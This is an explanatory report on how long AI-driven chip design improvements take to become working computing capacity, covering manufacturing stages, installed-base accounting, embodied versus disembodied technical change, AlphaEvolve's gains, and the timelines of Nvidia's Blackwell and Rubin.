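# Why AI-designed chip improvements take time to reach working compute

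## How an AI chip is designed, made and put to work

AI chips are processors specialized for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's Blackwell processors, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Engineers have long used software to design such chips, and some of that software is now AI. Google regularly uses an AI coding agent to help design its next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Better chips make better AI systems possible, and those systems may then help design the next chips, so forecasts of AI progress depend partly on how quickly this cycle runs.

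If an AI system designed a chip twice as good as the best one on sale, the design would add nothing to the world's computing power at first, because it would still be a set of files. Companies would have to turn the files into patterned silicon, the silicon into finished processors, and the processors into working machines in a building with enough electricity. Even then, the first new chips would add little to the total, because millions of older ones are already in use. A better training algorithm mostly avoids this problem, since it can often run on existing chips. How much the delay matters depends on how long each stage takes, how quickly new chips come to provide more computing power than old ones, and whether AI can shorten the stages as well as improve the designs.

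### From architecture to data center

The work starts at a chip designer, such as Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon or Huawei. Its engineers decide what the chip must do and then choose its architecture, meaning the blocks of logic it contains and the connections between them. They design some blocks themselves and license others ready-made. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that, in the detailed design stage, engineers write an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and electronic design automation software translates it into a physical layout. The engineers simulate the circuit, scan its code for errors and write formal proofs about parts of the logic. When cost and performance conflict, they revise the specification and repeat the process. AI systems can take part in this work because it is all done on computers.

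Designers fit a chip's layout to one particular manufacturing process, using a "process design kit", a package of technical information about that process that the factory supplies. They therefore cannot simply send the files to whichever factory has room.

Companies sometimes split the design work. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), Google designs the TPU's high-level architecture, while Broadcom, another chip designer, handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders.

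Tape-out is when the designer hands over the finished design for manufacture. Mask makers first turn the design into photomasks, each of which works like a stencil for printing a pattern onto silicon with light. They write the patterns with light or electron beams, etch them and inspect them for defects. Changing the circuit later requires new masks.

The masks go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Most AI chip designers don't own a fab, so they hire a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. Samsung also makes advanced processors, and Intel is trying to win more outside customers for its fabs.

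Inside the fab, machines coat a wafer, usually 300 millimeters across, with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light through a mask. They develop the pattern, etch away the material it leaves exposed, and wash off the coating. They repeat this with different patterns, first to form the transistors and then to form the metal wiring that connects them. The fab processes the whole wafer together, so many transistors form at once, but each wafer must go through hundreds of steps in order. Some chips come out defective. The yield is the share of chips that work, so a fab with a low yield produces fewer working chips from the same number of wafers.

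Fabs depend on equipment makers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names ASML and Applied Materials among them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on a chip.

Meanwhile, other factories make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies with vertical connections running through the silicon. It sits right beside the processor so that data can reach the arithmetic circuits quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) treats memory capacity, yield and packaging as no less important than the processor die. Improving the processor's layout does not increase the supply of HBM, which Epoch AI describes as the most expensive component of an AI chip and perhaps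 the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

In advanced packaging, manufacturers cut the finished wafer into individual processor dies, test them, and mount the good ones together with memory stacks. TSMC's technique for this, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), places the processor and memory on a shared base that carries signals between them. Nvidia's H100 has six memory stacks around the processor, although some versions use only five. The packaged chip then goes through final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages.

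Packaged chips must be built into larger systems before they can train anything. Contract manufacturers mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. A chip designer can leave much of the physical work to others. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company buys wafers from foundries such as TSMC and Samsung, buys memory from the three HBM makers, and hires firms such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly and testing. Of its roughly 42,000 employees, 31,000 work in research and development. Customers may install something much larger than a chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, for example, includes a liquid-cooled system that joins 72 AI processors to 36 conventional ones.

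In the last stage, the company that runs the data center, usually a cloud operator, has to supply the building, power, cooling and network. Without power, the chips sit in a warehouse. Ownership is concentrated at this stage too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Many AI developers rent the computing capacity they use.

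### Counting chips in service

The chips that companies sell each quarter add to the installed base, which is all the AI chips in service at a given time. A new design can change only the chips being added, so the installed base changes as the new chips accumulate and companies retire old ones.

Measuring either requires a common unit, because a newer AI chip may do several times the work of an older one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, uses the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. About one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips count as one. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8-bit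 arithmetic because the major laboratories now use it widely.

In these units the flow at the end of 2025 was about 4.5 million a quarter. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of fourth-quarter shipments, gives Nvidia 2.96 million H100-equivalents and Google 976,000, with AMD, Amazon and Huawei well behind. For the stock, Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then but that only about 16 million were in operation. The gap comes from an assumption that chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and it is indeed close to one quarter's shipments. With a longer lag the working figure would be lower. (The number of physical chips shipped by late 2025 was also roughly 20 million, which invites confusion. The two totals coincide only because stronger and weaker chips happened to balance.)

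These estimates are fairly loose. For most ranges in the sales database, the high end is about twice the low end. The database also does not subtract retired chips, though retirements probably make little difference in a stock growing this fast. A sale also comes in the middle of the process. Epoch AI points out that finished chips usually go on sale some time after factories have made their main parts, and buyers then have to install them.

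A chip with twice the computing power of a TPUv7 would equal 4.6 H100s. The first 100,000 such chips would add 460,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. If the same factory lines would otherwise have made 100,000 ordinary TPUv7s, half of that addition would have come anyway, and the better design would account for only about 1.4%. The stock has grown since then, so the share is now even smaller. But that growth also means larger shipments, which eventually allow a new design to make up most of the stock.

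The H100-equivalent measures a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic speed. Real performance can fall well short of that peak, for example when the chip has to wait for data from memory. An AI-designed improvement to the way a chip moves data might therefore make it much more useful without changing its H100-equivalent rating.

### Effective compute

Software improvements do not appear in a count of chips either. For these, researchers use effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it:

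effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the physical compute behind AI training has recently grown about 4.2 times a year, and that better algorithms have contributed growth of about 3 times a year. Multiplied together, these give 12.6, which the paper treats as roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute.

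Because the two factors multiply, a 10% improvement in either one would raise effective compute by 10% if it applied everywhere. In practice, software improvements can reach chips already in service, while a better chip design reaches only new ones. A 10% software improvement that every chip in service could use would be worth 1.6 million H100-equivalents on the stock at the end of 2025. A 10% better chip design, adopted at once in every AI chip that every company ships, would be worth about 450,000 in its first full quarter of shipments. Both cases are generous, because real software gains often help only one company's models or one kind of task, and no single design goes into every chip. Even under more modest assumptions, the software figure would still start from the whole stock and the design figure from one quarter's shipments.

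### Three kinds of AI-driven gain

The usual way of sorting these improvements comes from the March 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill. They examined whether AI systems that improve AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capabilities. They distinguished three feedback loops that might cause it, each driven by a different kind of improvement.

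A software gain is an improvement in algorithms, training, data or code that needs no new hardware. For example, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose computer programs, automated tests score them, and the models build on the best ones in the next round. The system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources without new chips.

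A chip-technology gain is an improvement in the quality of chips, through their design, the manufacturing process or the factory equipment. AlphaEvolve also produced a gain of this kind. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices, the central operation in AI models. After the change passed checks that the circuit still worked correctly, Google integrated it into an upcoming TPU. Google DeepMind does not say how much the change saves. The TPUs already in Google's data centers could not benefit from it.

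A chip-production gain is an increase in the number of chips made. The Forethought paper's main example, which is still hypothetical, is robots that build and run chip factories and also mine and transport the raw materials. Even if the chips were no better than today's, there would be more of them, and the AI systems running on them could design better robots to build more factories.

These kinds overlap, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call the choice of three "natural but somewhat arbitrary". A process improvement that raises a fab's yield comes from research on chip technology, but its effect is more chips from the same wafers. The chip-technology category is also very wide. It includes research at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and a gain at one of these companies may take much longer to reach working chips than a gain at another. A foundry can often start making a new chip design with the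 machines it has. If ASML improves its lithography machines, someone must build the new machines and install them in a fab before the first better chip can go into production.

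## Improvements that existing chips can use and improvements that need new chips

Economists distinguish between disembodied and embodied technical change. Disembodied change, such as managers organizing a factory's work better, can raise the output of every machine in the building, however old. Embodied change exists only in new equipment, so the factory has to buy a better machine to benefit from it. The same distinction applies to AI-driven improvements to computing. Existing chips can use a disembodied improvement as soon as it is finished, but an embodied improvement exists only in newly made hardware.

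### The vintage model

The economist Robert Solow, who later won a Nobel Prize, treated all technical change as disembodied in a famous 1957 paper. He wrote a country's output as

output = z × F(capital, labor)

where F is a function that turns capital and labor into output, and z is the state of technology. Since z multiplies everything, a 2% rise in z adds 2% to the output of a mill full of old looms, just as it does for a mill with new ones.

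In 1960 Solow criticized this approach for assuming that "old and new capital equipment participate equally in technical progress" (quoted in Greenwood and Jovanovic, *Accounting for Growth*, 2001). He pointed out that many innovations have to be built into new equipment before they have any effect, so they raise output only as firms add or replace equipment.

His 1960 paper therefore set out a vintage model, in which each machine keeps the technology of the year it was built. Technology now enters through investment:

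yearly change in capital = q × investment − wear on existing capital

Here q is the amount of effective equipment that one unit of spending buys. A machine bought when q was 1 still counts as 1 after q rises to 2, apart from wear. The total stock is the sum of all past purchases, each weighted by the q of its year and reduced for wear. Without new investment, no rise in q increases output.

A count of AI chips in H100-equivalents is a sum of this kind. Each chip's weight, such as 2.3 for a TPUv7, stays the same for as long as the chip runs. The count needs to be adjusted to date each chip's technology from its tape-out rather than its manufacture, so a chip made in 2026 from a design taped out in 2024 counts as 2024 technology.

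The formula for effective compute combines Solow's two ideas. Physical compute is the stock of chips of different vintages, and software efficiency corresponds to z because it multiplies the whole stock.

Old equipment can improve a good deal in this second way. Greenwood and Jovanovic give the example of the Lawrence No. 2 cotton mill in the United States, whose detailed inventories show no new equipment between 1836 and 1856. Output per hour still grew by 2.3% a year, or nearly 60% over the two decades, presumably because the workers were learning to get more out of the same machines.

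### How much growth has needed new equipment

Economists use prices to measure embodied change across a whole economy. If equipment makers improve faster than other producers, a given machine should become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Economists have to adjust the machine's price for quality, and for computers the adjustment is very large. The Cleveland Fed's *How Much of Economic Growth Is Fueled by Investment-Specific Technological Progress* (1999) compares a 1970 IBM mainframe, which cost about $4.7 million and ran 12.5 million instructions per second, with a late-1990s personal computer, which cost under $1,000 and ran 166 million. The price of one million instructions per second fell from $373,933 to about $6.

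Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997) used this approach in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* to divide postwar US growth between the two sources, and attributed the larger part to better capital goods. In *The new view of growth and business cycles*, Fisher puts their estimate at about 60% of all improvements in productivity.

Greenwood and Jovanovic repeated the calculation. They found that the relative price of equipment fell by about 4% a year, so they took q to be growing at 4%. Disembodied technology, z, grew at only 0.38%. In their model, 17% of national income goes to equipment, 13% to structures and 70% to labor. Better equipment therefore adds 0.17 ÷ 0.70 × 4%, or about 0.97 percentage points, to long-run annual growth, and disembodied change adds 0.38% ÷ 0.70, or about 0.54 points. In their accounting, these are 63% and 35% of output growth.

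The Cleveland Fed's figures are somewhat lower, with 37% of growth coming from better equipment, 15% from better structures, and the other 48% disembodied. It used a slower fall in equipment prices, 3.2% a year, and allowed for progress in buildings, inferred from the higher rents on newer offices. All these estimates assume that prices follow costs. A seller with little competition can keep the benefit of a better product as profit, in which case prices understate technical progress. That would be a serious problem for AI chips, and is one reason to measure their progress in operations per second instead of prices.

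The economist Edward Denison argued in 1964 that the distinction between improvements existing equipment can use and those that need new equipment hardly mattered for American policy, because making the capital stock a year younger on average would have little effect on output. Greenwood and Jovanovic answer that different sources of growth call for different policies. Denison's argument also depends on equipment improving slowly, as it did in the economy as a whole. The TPUv7 reached customers about three years after the H100 and has 2.3 times its peak speed, an improvement of roughly 32% a year. This comparison is crude because the chips come from different companies and it ignores their prices, but at anything near that rate, a year's delay matters much more than it did for equipment such as looms and lathes.

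Fisher points out that a cheaper way of making the same machine has the same economic effect as a better machine, because either way a given amount of labor and equipment creates more productive capacity. A higher yield in a fab is therefore also an embodied gain, since it doesn't improve the chips already in service.

### A test, and one system that produced both kinds of gain

Improvements can be sorted by the fraction of the installed base that could use them the day after they are finished. This fraction ranges from zero for a purely embodied gain, which needs new chips, to one for a purely disembodied gain, which every existing chip can use. It should be measured in H100-equivalents, so that a large modern chip counts for more than a small old one. The size of the gain should be measured separately, because an improvement that every chip can use may still be tiny.

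AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-writing system, has produced gains at both ends of the scale. Its scheduling rule is close to purely disembodied, at least inside Google, where existing machines can use it. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the rule places jobs to reduce "stranded resources", such as spare processor time on a machine that has run out of memory. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the rule had already been in use for more than a year. It recovers 0.7% of all Google's computing resources, not only of its AI chips. Other companies' data centers benefit only if they have a similar problem and Google shares the solution.

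AlphaEvolve also sped up code that runs on the chips. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in one of Gemini's kernels, the small, heavily used routines that do most of a model's arithmetic. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall saving depends on how much of the training time the kernel takes up. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for only about 5% of training time. Google was using the improvement by May 2025.

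A larger speedup, of up to 32.5%, came from rewriting low-level instructions for FlashAttention, a routine that carries out a central step in most language models. These instructions run on graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells. Engineers usually leave such instructions alone because compilers, the programs that translate code into a chip's own instructions, already optimize them heavily. Google DeepMind did not say whether or when the faster version went into regular use.

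In May 2025 the TPU that would contain the circuit change was still "upcoming". A year later Google DeepMind quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve, apparently the same one, had gone into the silicon of "our next-generation TPUs". The company didn't name the chip or give a date for its entry into service. Google has released several chips since, and Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counted four new TPU systems in a single year by November, so the circuit may well be running by now. But the scheduling rule had been saving computing time for at least two years when Google was still describing the circuit as part of its next generation.

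That comparison gives only a rough measure of the hardware delay, because Google DeepMind has not said when AlphaEvolve found either improvement, but it does show why the two proceed at different speeds. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to code for computing on encrypted data, explains that AlphaEvolve compiles every program it proposes and keeps only the correct ones. Engineers can run code for an existing chip on that chip and measure its speed. For a new circuit, they have to rely on simulation and proof until the first chips come back from manufacturing. A mistake found after that may require new masks, whereas engineers can usually undo a bad software update the same day.

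### Number formats

Low-precision arithmetic is harder to classify. AI models consist largely of numbers, and for years researchers trained them using 32 bits for each number, a format called FP32. With fewer bits, a chip can move and multiply more numbers per second but loses some accuracy. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits per number, and FP8 uses 8. BF16 uses more of its bits for range and fewer for precision than FP16 does, which makes training less likely to break down.

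Switching to a new number format can require changes only to the training code, but the full increase in speed comes only on chips with circuits built for that format. An older chip can store numbers in 8 bits and convert them to 16 before multiplying, which saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has no circuits for the 8-bit format FP8, while its successor, the H100, does. A new method of training in FP8 would therefore be immediately useful on the H100s already in service and much less useful on the A100s.

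Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) measured how quickly AI developers adopted new formats for training. The researchers used a language model to search technical reports and code for 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025, and could identify the training format for 272 of them. FP16 and BF16 each began to spread within two years, reached half of new models in about the third year, and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same course, it will be the standard for training by around 2028. 4-bit formats may come next, although it is still difficult to keep training stable at that precision.

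The method seems sound. The researchers checked 194 cases by hand and found eight errors, and a larger set of 570 models showed much the same trends. But the sample lacks many of the most important recent models, because leading companies now publish little about how they train. Epoch AI also found that early adopters of a new format tend to be among the models trained with the most computing power, often in the top tenth for their year. A count of models gives each of these the same weight as a small university project, so the switch probably happens sooner when measured by computing power. This would also explain why the major laboratories already use 8-bit arithmetic widely while the forecast for models in general is 2028.

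Only part of the three to four years is spent waiting for hardware. Researchers also have to learn how to train reliably in the new format, and others have to decide that it is worth adopting. Economists have found the same pattern in factories. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite a study of 2,000 firms in which a plant's productivity rose by 15% over its first fourteen years as people learned to run it. A new chip can therefore contain capacity that hardly anyone uses at first. Once software can use that capacity, it becomes available on every chip that has the circuits, including those installed years before.

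### Reprogrammable chips and software updates

Some chips let their owners change the circuit itself. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) contains many small logic blocks joined by switchable wiring. A configuration file sets what each block does and how the blocks connect, and the owner can load a new file after the chip is installed. If AlphaEvolve had designed its arithmetic circuit for an FPGA, Google could have sent the design to machines already in use once it passed its checks. By the test, this would be a disembodied gain, even though it is a change in circuit design.

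The switches and spare wiring that make an FPGA reconfigurable take up area and slow the signals, so a circuit on an FPGA is larger and slower and uses more power than the same circuit made permanently in silicon. These drawbacks have been too great for training large models, and the processors from Nvidia, Google and Amazon that make up most of the installed base have fixed circuits. FPGAs allow some improved circuits to be used without waiting for a factory, but they do little to shorten the wait for AI computing as a whole.

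Software updates matter much more in practice. Chip companies keep improving their compilers, their libraries of ready-made kernels, and the drivers through which a computer controls their chips, so a chip can become faster after it is sold. The more closely an update is fitted to particular hardware, the fewer chips it works on. A scheduling rule hardly depends on the type of chip, but a kernel tuned to the memory and instructions of one generation may need rewriting for the next. The FlashAttention speedup is closer to the tuned kernel.

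Updates can bring a chip's real performance closer to its theoretical peak, but they can't raise the peak, which depends on the number of arithmetic circuits and how fast they run. If a chip already runs at 80% of its peak, no kernel doing the same operations can make it more than 25% faster. A larger speedup requires either a new chip or a method that uses fewer operations.

### Code for chips that do not exist yet

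Some software improvements have to wait for a new chip. Engineers commonly write compilers and kernels for a new processor while it is still in development, and test them on simulators. This code doesn't need to be manufactured, but no chip already installed can use it. Writing it early means it is ready when the first chips are made, so its development adds less to the total delay.

Improvements to chipmaking tools can belong to both categories at once. According to Google DeepMind, the chip-manufacturing company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its computational lithography software several times faster. This software calculates how the patterns on a mask will print on a wafer. Substrate could run the faster program on its existing computers immediately, so as an improvement to simulation it was disembodied. But if the simulations lead to better chips, a fab will still have to make them.

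Software can also be built into hardware. *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* (James, 2026) describes a Google project for a server chip with part of the Gemini model's architecture etched into the silicon. Engineers on the project reportedly expect it to process 6 to 10 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that language models work with) per watt as the latest TPUs. An earlier version would also have fixed the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, into the silicon.

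A chip like this closely resembles Solow's vintage machine. An ordinary TPU can run next year's Gemini even if researchers have completely changed its architecture. A chip with part of the architecture built in could lose some or all of its advantage after such a change, and one with fixed weights could not run even a newly trained version of the same model. This specialization makes the hardware more efficient but prevents it from using some later software improvements. It becomes more attractive if model architectures stabilize, and riskier if AI systems begin to find better ones quickly.

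### What decides the degree

These cases range from improvements that existing chips can use to those that need new chips, with the scheduling rule near the first end and the TPU circuit at the second. An improvement's place in this range depends mainly on whether it changes something fixed during manufacturing. Job schedules, training methods and kernels can be changed after a chip is made, but the width of its multipliers cannot, unless the chip is an FPGA.

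Many software gains depend on a particular hardware feature, so how soon they can be widely used depends on how many installed chips already have it. In 2021, before the H100 went on sale, almost no chips could have taken full advantage of a breakthrough in FP8 training. Today a large part of the installed base could use the same breakthrough immediately, because companies have since bought many chips with FP8 circuits.

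Existing chips benefit from a compatible improvement only if their owners have the code. AlphaEvolve's best-known results served Google first, though outside organizations can now use the system on their own problems. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Google Cloud lists Oak Ridge National Laboratory as a user for generating GPU kernels. Each of these results helps with particular programs, so even a large gain for Klarna has a negligible effect on the world's total computing power.

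An improvement's value on its first day is roughly the share of installed chips that can run it, multiplied by the share of those chips' work that it affects and by the saving on that work. The faster Gemini kernel saved about 19% on about 5% of the work, which gives the 1% that Google reported for the chips training Gemini. If only half of those chips had been able to run the new kernel, the saving would have been about 0.5%. The TPU circuit saves nothing, however good its design, until the first TPUs containing it have been manufactured and installed.

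## From finished design to volume production

Turning a finished design into large numbers of chips usually takes about a year, and longer if the first version has a serious bug. Wafer processing accounts for most of that time, because a new chip normally goes through the fab at least twice. The first pass produces samples for engineers to test, and the second produces the chips that customers buy.

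### From tape-out to the first samples

Mask makers need one to two weeks after tape-out. In a survey that Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, reported in 2017, they took 7 to 13 days to make and ship a mask, depending on the manufacturing process. They expected 9.5 days for the 10- and 7-nanometer processes then arriving. (These names are now mostly labels, with smaller numbers for newer generations.) A leading-edge chip needs dozens of masks, but mask makers can work on several at once, and the fab can start once it has the first few. Writing the pattern was the slowest step, and a new machine with 262,144 electron beams had just cut it from 30 hours to 10. Patterns have become more complicated since, so one to two weeks is probably still about right.

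Wafer processing takes much longer. Engineers estimate it by multiplying two numbers:

wafer processing time = number of mask layers × days per layer

Each layer takes one round of printing and etching, often with heating or the deposition of new material. Robert Leachman, who studies chip factories at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that an average fab takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best about 0.8. A 28-nanometer chip has 40 to 50 layers. The article projected 80 to 85 at 7 nanometers and perhaps 100 at 5 nanometers, unless fabs adopted extreme ultraviolet lithography, which can print some patterns in one exposure instead of several. Fabs have adopted it, so 80 layers is a reasonable guess for a leading-edge chip today. At 1 to 1.5 days per layer, that chip would take 80 to 120 days, or 11 to 17 weeks.

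Other estimates are similar. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* put the time at about three months for TSMC's 5-nanometer process and well above that for its 3-nanometer process. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical figure of 120 days for 2-nanometer chips, though that figure comes from a new foundry advertising its own speed. The engineering website EmbeddedRelated quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 estimate of 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. EmbeddedRelated's own estimate is 1 to 2 days per layer, with the slower end more likely. But at two days per layer, an 80-layer chip would take about 23 weeks, which exceeds the association's upper limit.

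Packaging and testing add another three to six weeks. Six weeks is the industry association's upper figure, and three comes from Pericom, a maker of much simpler chips, which reported in 2013 that it could turn stored dies into finished products in three weeks or less. Three weeks is optimistic for an AI processor, which needs advanced packaging. Memory adds no time if enough is available, because its makers can produce it while the processor wafers are still in the fab.

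The designer therefore gets its first samples 15 to 25 weeks after tape-out.

### From samples to full volume

Engineers power up the samples, run software on them and look for faults. They can do some of this work before the samples exist. In April, Siemens (2026) described a system of reprogrammable chips that imitates a new processor's circuits, which lets Nvidia's engineers run large workloads on a design before it is manufactured. Fixing a fault found at this stage doesn't require another manufacturing run.

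Customers also test the samples in their own servers, a step called qualification. Chip companies seldom publish how long debugging or qualification takes. Qualification doesn't have to add to the total time, because the designer can order production wafers while customers are still testing. However, a customer may then find a bug that makes those wafers worthless.

The fab then ramps up production. Its early wafers usually yield fewer working chips than later ones, and its engineers have to find out why. The industry association allowed about 24 weeks for perfecting a process and raising its yield and volume. Nvidia has sometimes moved faster. Its H100 was shipping by October 2022, and by the quarter ending in January 2023 it was bringing in much more revenue than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI.

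The chips also have to go into racks. Nvidia's Blackwell systems use seven types of Nvidia chip, the company's finance chief said in CRN's *Nvidia*, a 2024 report on Nvidia's results. If one type is late, it can hold up racks even when all the main processors are ready.

The table adds these stages together. In the low case, the first version of the chip works. In the high case, every stage is slow and the chip needs one full respin, a correction that requires a complete new set of masks and another pass through the fab. The times for debugging and rack assembly are assumptions. Both cases assume that customers finish qualification while the production wafers are in the fab.

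| Stage | Low case (weeks) | High case (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| First masks | 1 | 2 |
| Sample wafers | 11 | 17 |
| Packaging and testing the samples | 3 | 6 |
| Debugging | 4 | 8 |
| Full respin | 0 | 25 |
| Production wafers | 11 | 17 |
| Packaging and testing | 3 | 6 |
| **Production lead time** | **33** | **81** |
| Rack assembly and testing | 2 | 6 |
| Ramp | 13 | 24 |
| **Tape-out to full volume** | **48** | **111** |

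The production lead time is just under 8 months in the low case and about 19 months in the high case. Without the respin, the high case would take 56 weeks, or 13 months. Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the time from tape-out to a commercially acceptable yield at about a year for advanced processes, which is between the two cases, and at three to six months for older ones.

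The 111-week total is probably too pessimistic, because a fab starts learning how to raise its yield as soon as it makes the first sample wafers, so part of the ramp overlaps with earlier stages. But neither case includes the wait for a slot at the fab or packaging plant. When capacity is short, that wait could be longer than any stage in the table.

### Bugs found after tape-out

Some bugs remain at tape-out because engineers can test only a tiny part of a chip's behavior before it exists. Siemens presents its system for this testing as a breakthrough because it can capture trillions of clock cycles within days. A finished processor running at two billion cycles a second completes about 170 trillion in one day, so the first samples soon reach combinations of events that nobody has simulated.

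Engineers can work around some bugs by changing the software or switching off the faulty part of the chip. If they have to change the circuit, the delay depends on which layers they change. Transistors are made before the wiring, so fixing a bug in them means starting again with blank wafers. This takes 15 to 25 weeks for masks, wafer processing, packaging and testing, plus the time needed to find the cause.

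A wiring change can be much quicker if the company has kept some partly finished wafers that already have their transistors. The fab can then add the corrected wiring with new masks. EmbeddedRelated describes companies storing such wafers for a different reason, so that they can decide later which of several products to make from them. Pericom needed as little as five weeks to turn them into finished chips. An AI processor would take longer because it has more layers of wiring and a more difficult package, but its designer would still avoid repeating the transistor steps.

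Respins are very common. The *2026 Functional Verification Study*, by Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group, surveyed 604 people working on chip projects. Of these, 320 worked on chips with permanently fixed circuits, which include AI processors, and the rest worked on FPGAs. Only 5% of the first group reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production. The share was 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* reports that earlier surveys found 24% in 2022 and 32% in 2020.

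The fall since 2024 is too large to be chance. If all 320 people answered the question, 5% is only 16 of them, but the margin of error is just two or three percentage points either way. The longer trend is less certain because the researchers changed how they recruited participants in 2024. Siemens EDA sells software for finding bugs before tape-out, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Many of the other 95% of first versions work well enough for engineers to test software on them, and some companies plan a second version from the start.

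Siemens EDA does not claim to know what caused the decline. Logic errors are still a major reason for respins, but participants also blamed firmware, security, power, timing and other system-wide problems. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, about the 2024 results, adds that the decline was especially sharp at companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the big cloud operators. This matters for AI because Google, Amazon and others now design their own AI chips. An experienced designer like Nvidia may well do better than average, though it doesn't publish a success rate.

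The low case in the table is therefore unusual. In the 2026 survey, the overwhelming majority of participants reported more than one version before production. For some of them, even the high case would be too short, because it includes only one respin.

### Blackwell and Rubin

Press accounts often treat any of four events as the arrival of a new chip: its announcement, the first samples sent to customers, the first commercial shipments, and shipment in large volume. These can be many months apart, and "in production" can refer to several points in between. In October 2021, for example, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company would start mass production of 3-nanometer chips in the second half of 2022 but would not see the revenue until the first quarter of 2023, because the wafers take so long to process. SemiAnalysis, which quoted Wei, noted that some outlets might call this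 a delay, although the planned start of production had not moved.

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024. CTech reported that a flaw emerged over the summer, and in August Nvidia told investors that it had changed one of the processor's masks to improve production yield. In November it said the correction had succeeded and that it had shipped 13,000 sample processors in the quarter to October. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said production was now "in full steam", according to Fortune (2024). Analysts told the magazine that production problems had delayed Blackwell by at least a quarter. That delay is at the short end for a full respin, so Nvidia may have redone only some of the layers, but it has not said how many.

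Nvidia also repeatedly asked suppliers to change the rack design because of overheating, according to a report cited by Fortune. A working chip therefore wasn't enough, and part of the delay may have come from rack design rather than chip fabrication.

Commercial shipments began in late 2024. Nvidia sold $11 billion worth of Blackwell products in the quarter to January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), about a third of its data center revenue by Epoch AI's estimate. At Epoch AI's estimated prices of $33,000 to $42,000 per processor, those sales would amount to roughly 300,000 processors, more than twenty times the previous quarter's samples. By then Nvidia had started shipping to several sites that would each hold 100,000 or more processors, according to AllMind AI's *Q4 2025 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*.

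Blackwell first led Nvidia's sales in the quarter to April 2025, when it made up nearly 70% of data center computing revenue. It reached that point about a year after Nvidia announced it and one quarter after the first large shipments, but sales of the older H100 and H200 rose again in the following quarter. Huang said Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell processors outside China by October 2025.

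Rubin's history looks much longer because Nvidia named it so early. In June 2024, before Blackwell was on sale, Huang said a platform called Rubin was in development for 2026 (Fortune, 2024). The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* reports that Nvidia had received the first Rubin silicon from its suppliers by the time it announced its results in November 2025. At that point, Nvidia planned to ramp up production in the second half of 2026.

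On August 26, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Companies can use terms like "full production" loosely. In the same press release, Huang said the platform was "now in full production", while the highlights described it as "ramping into full production". Neither phrase indicates how many racks customers had received.

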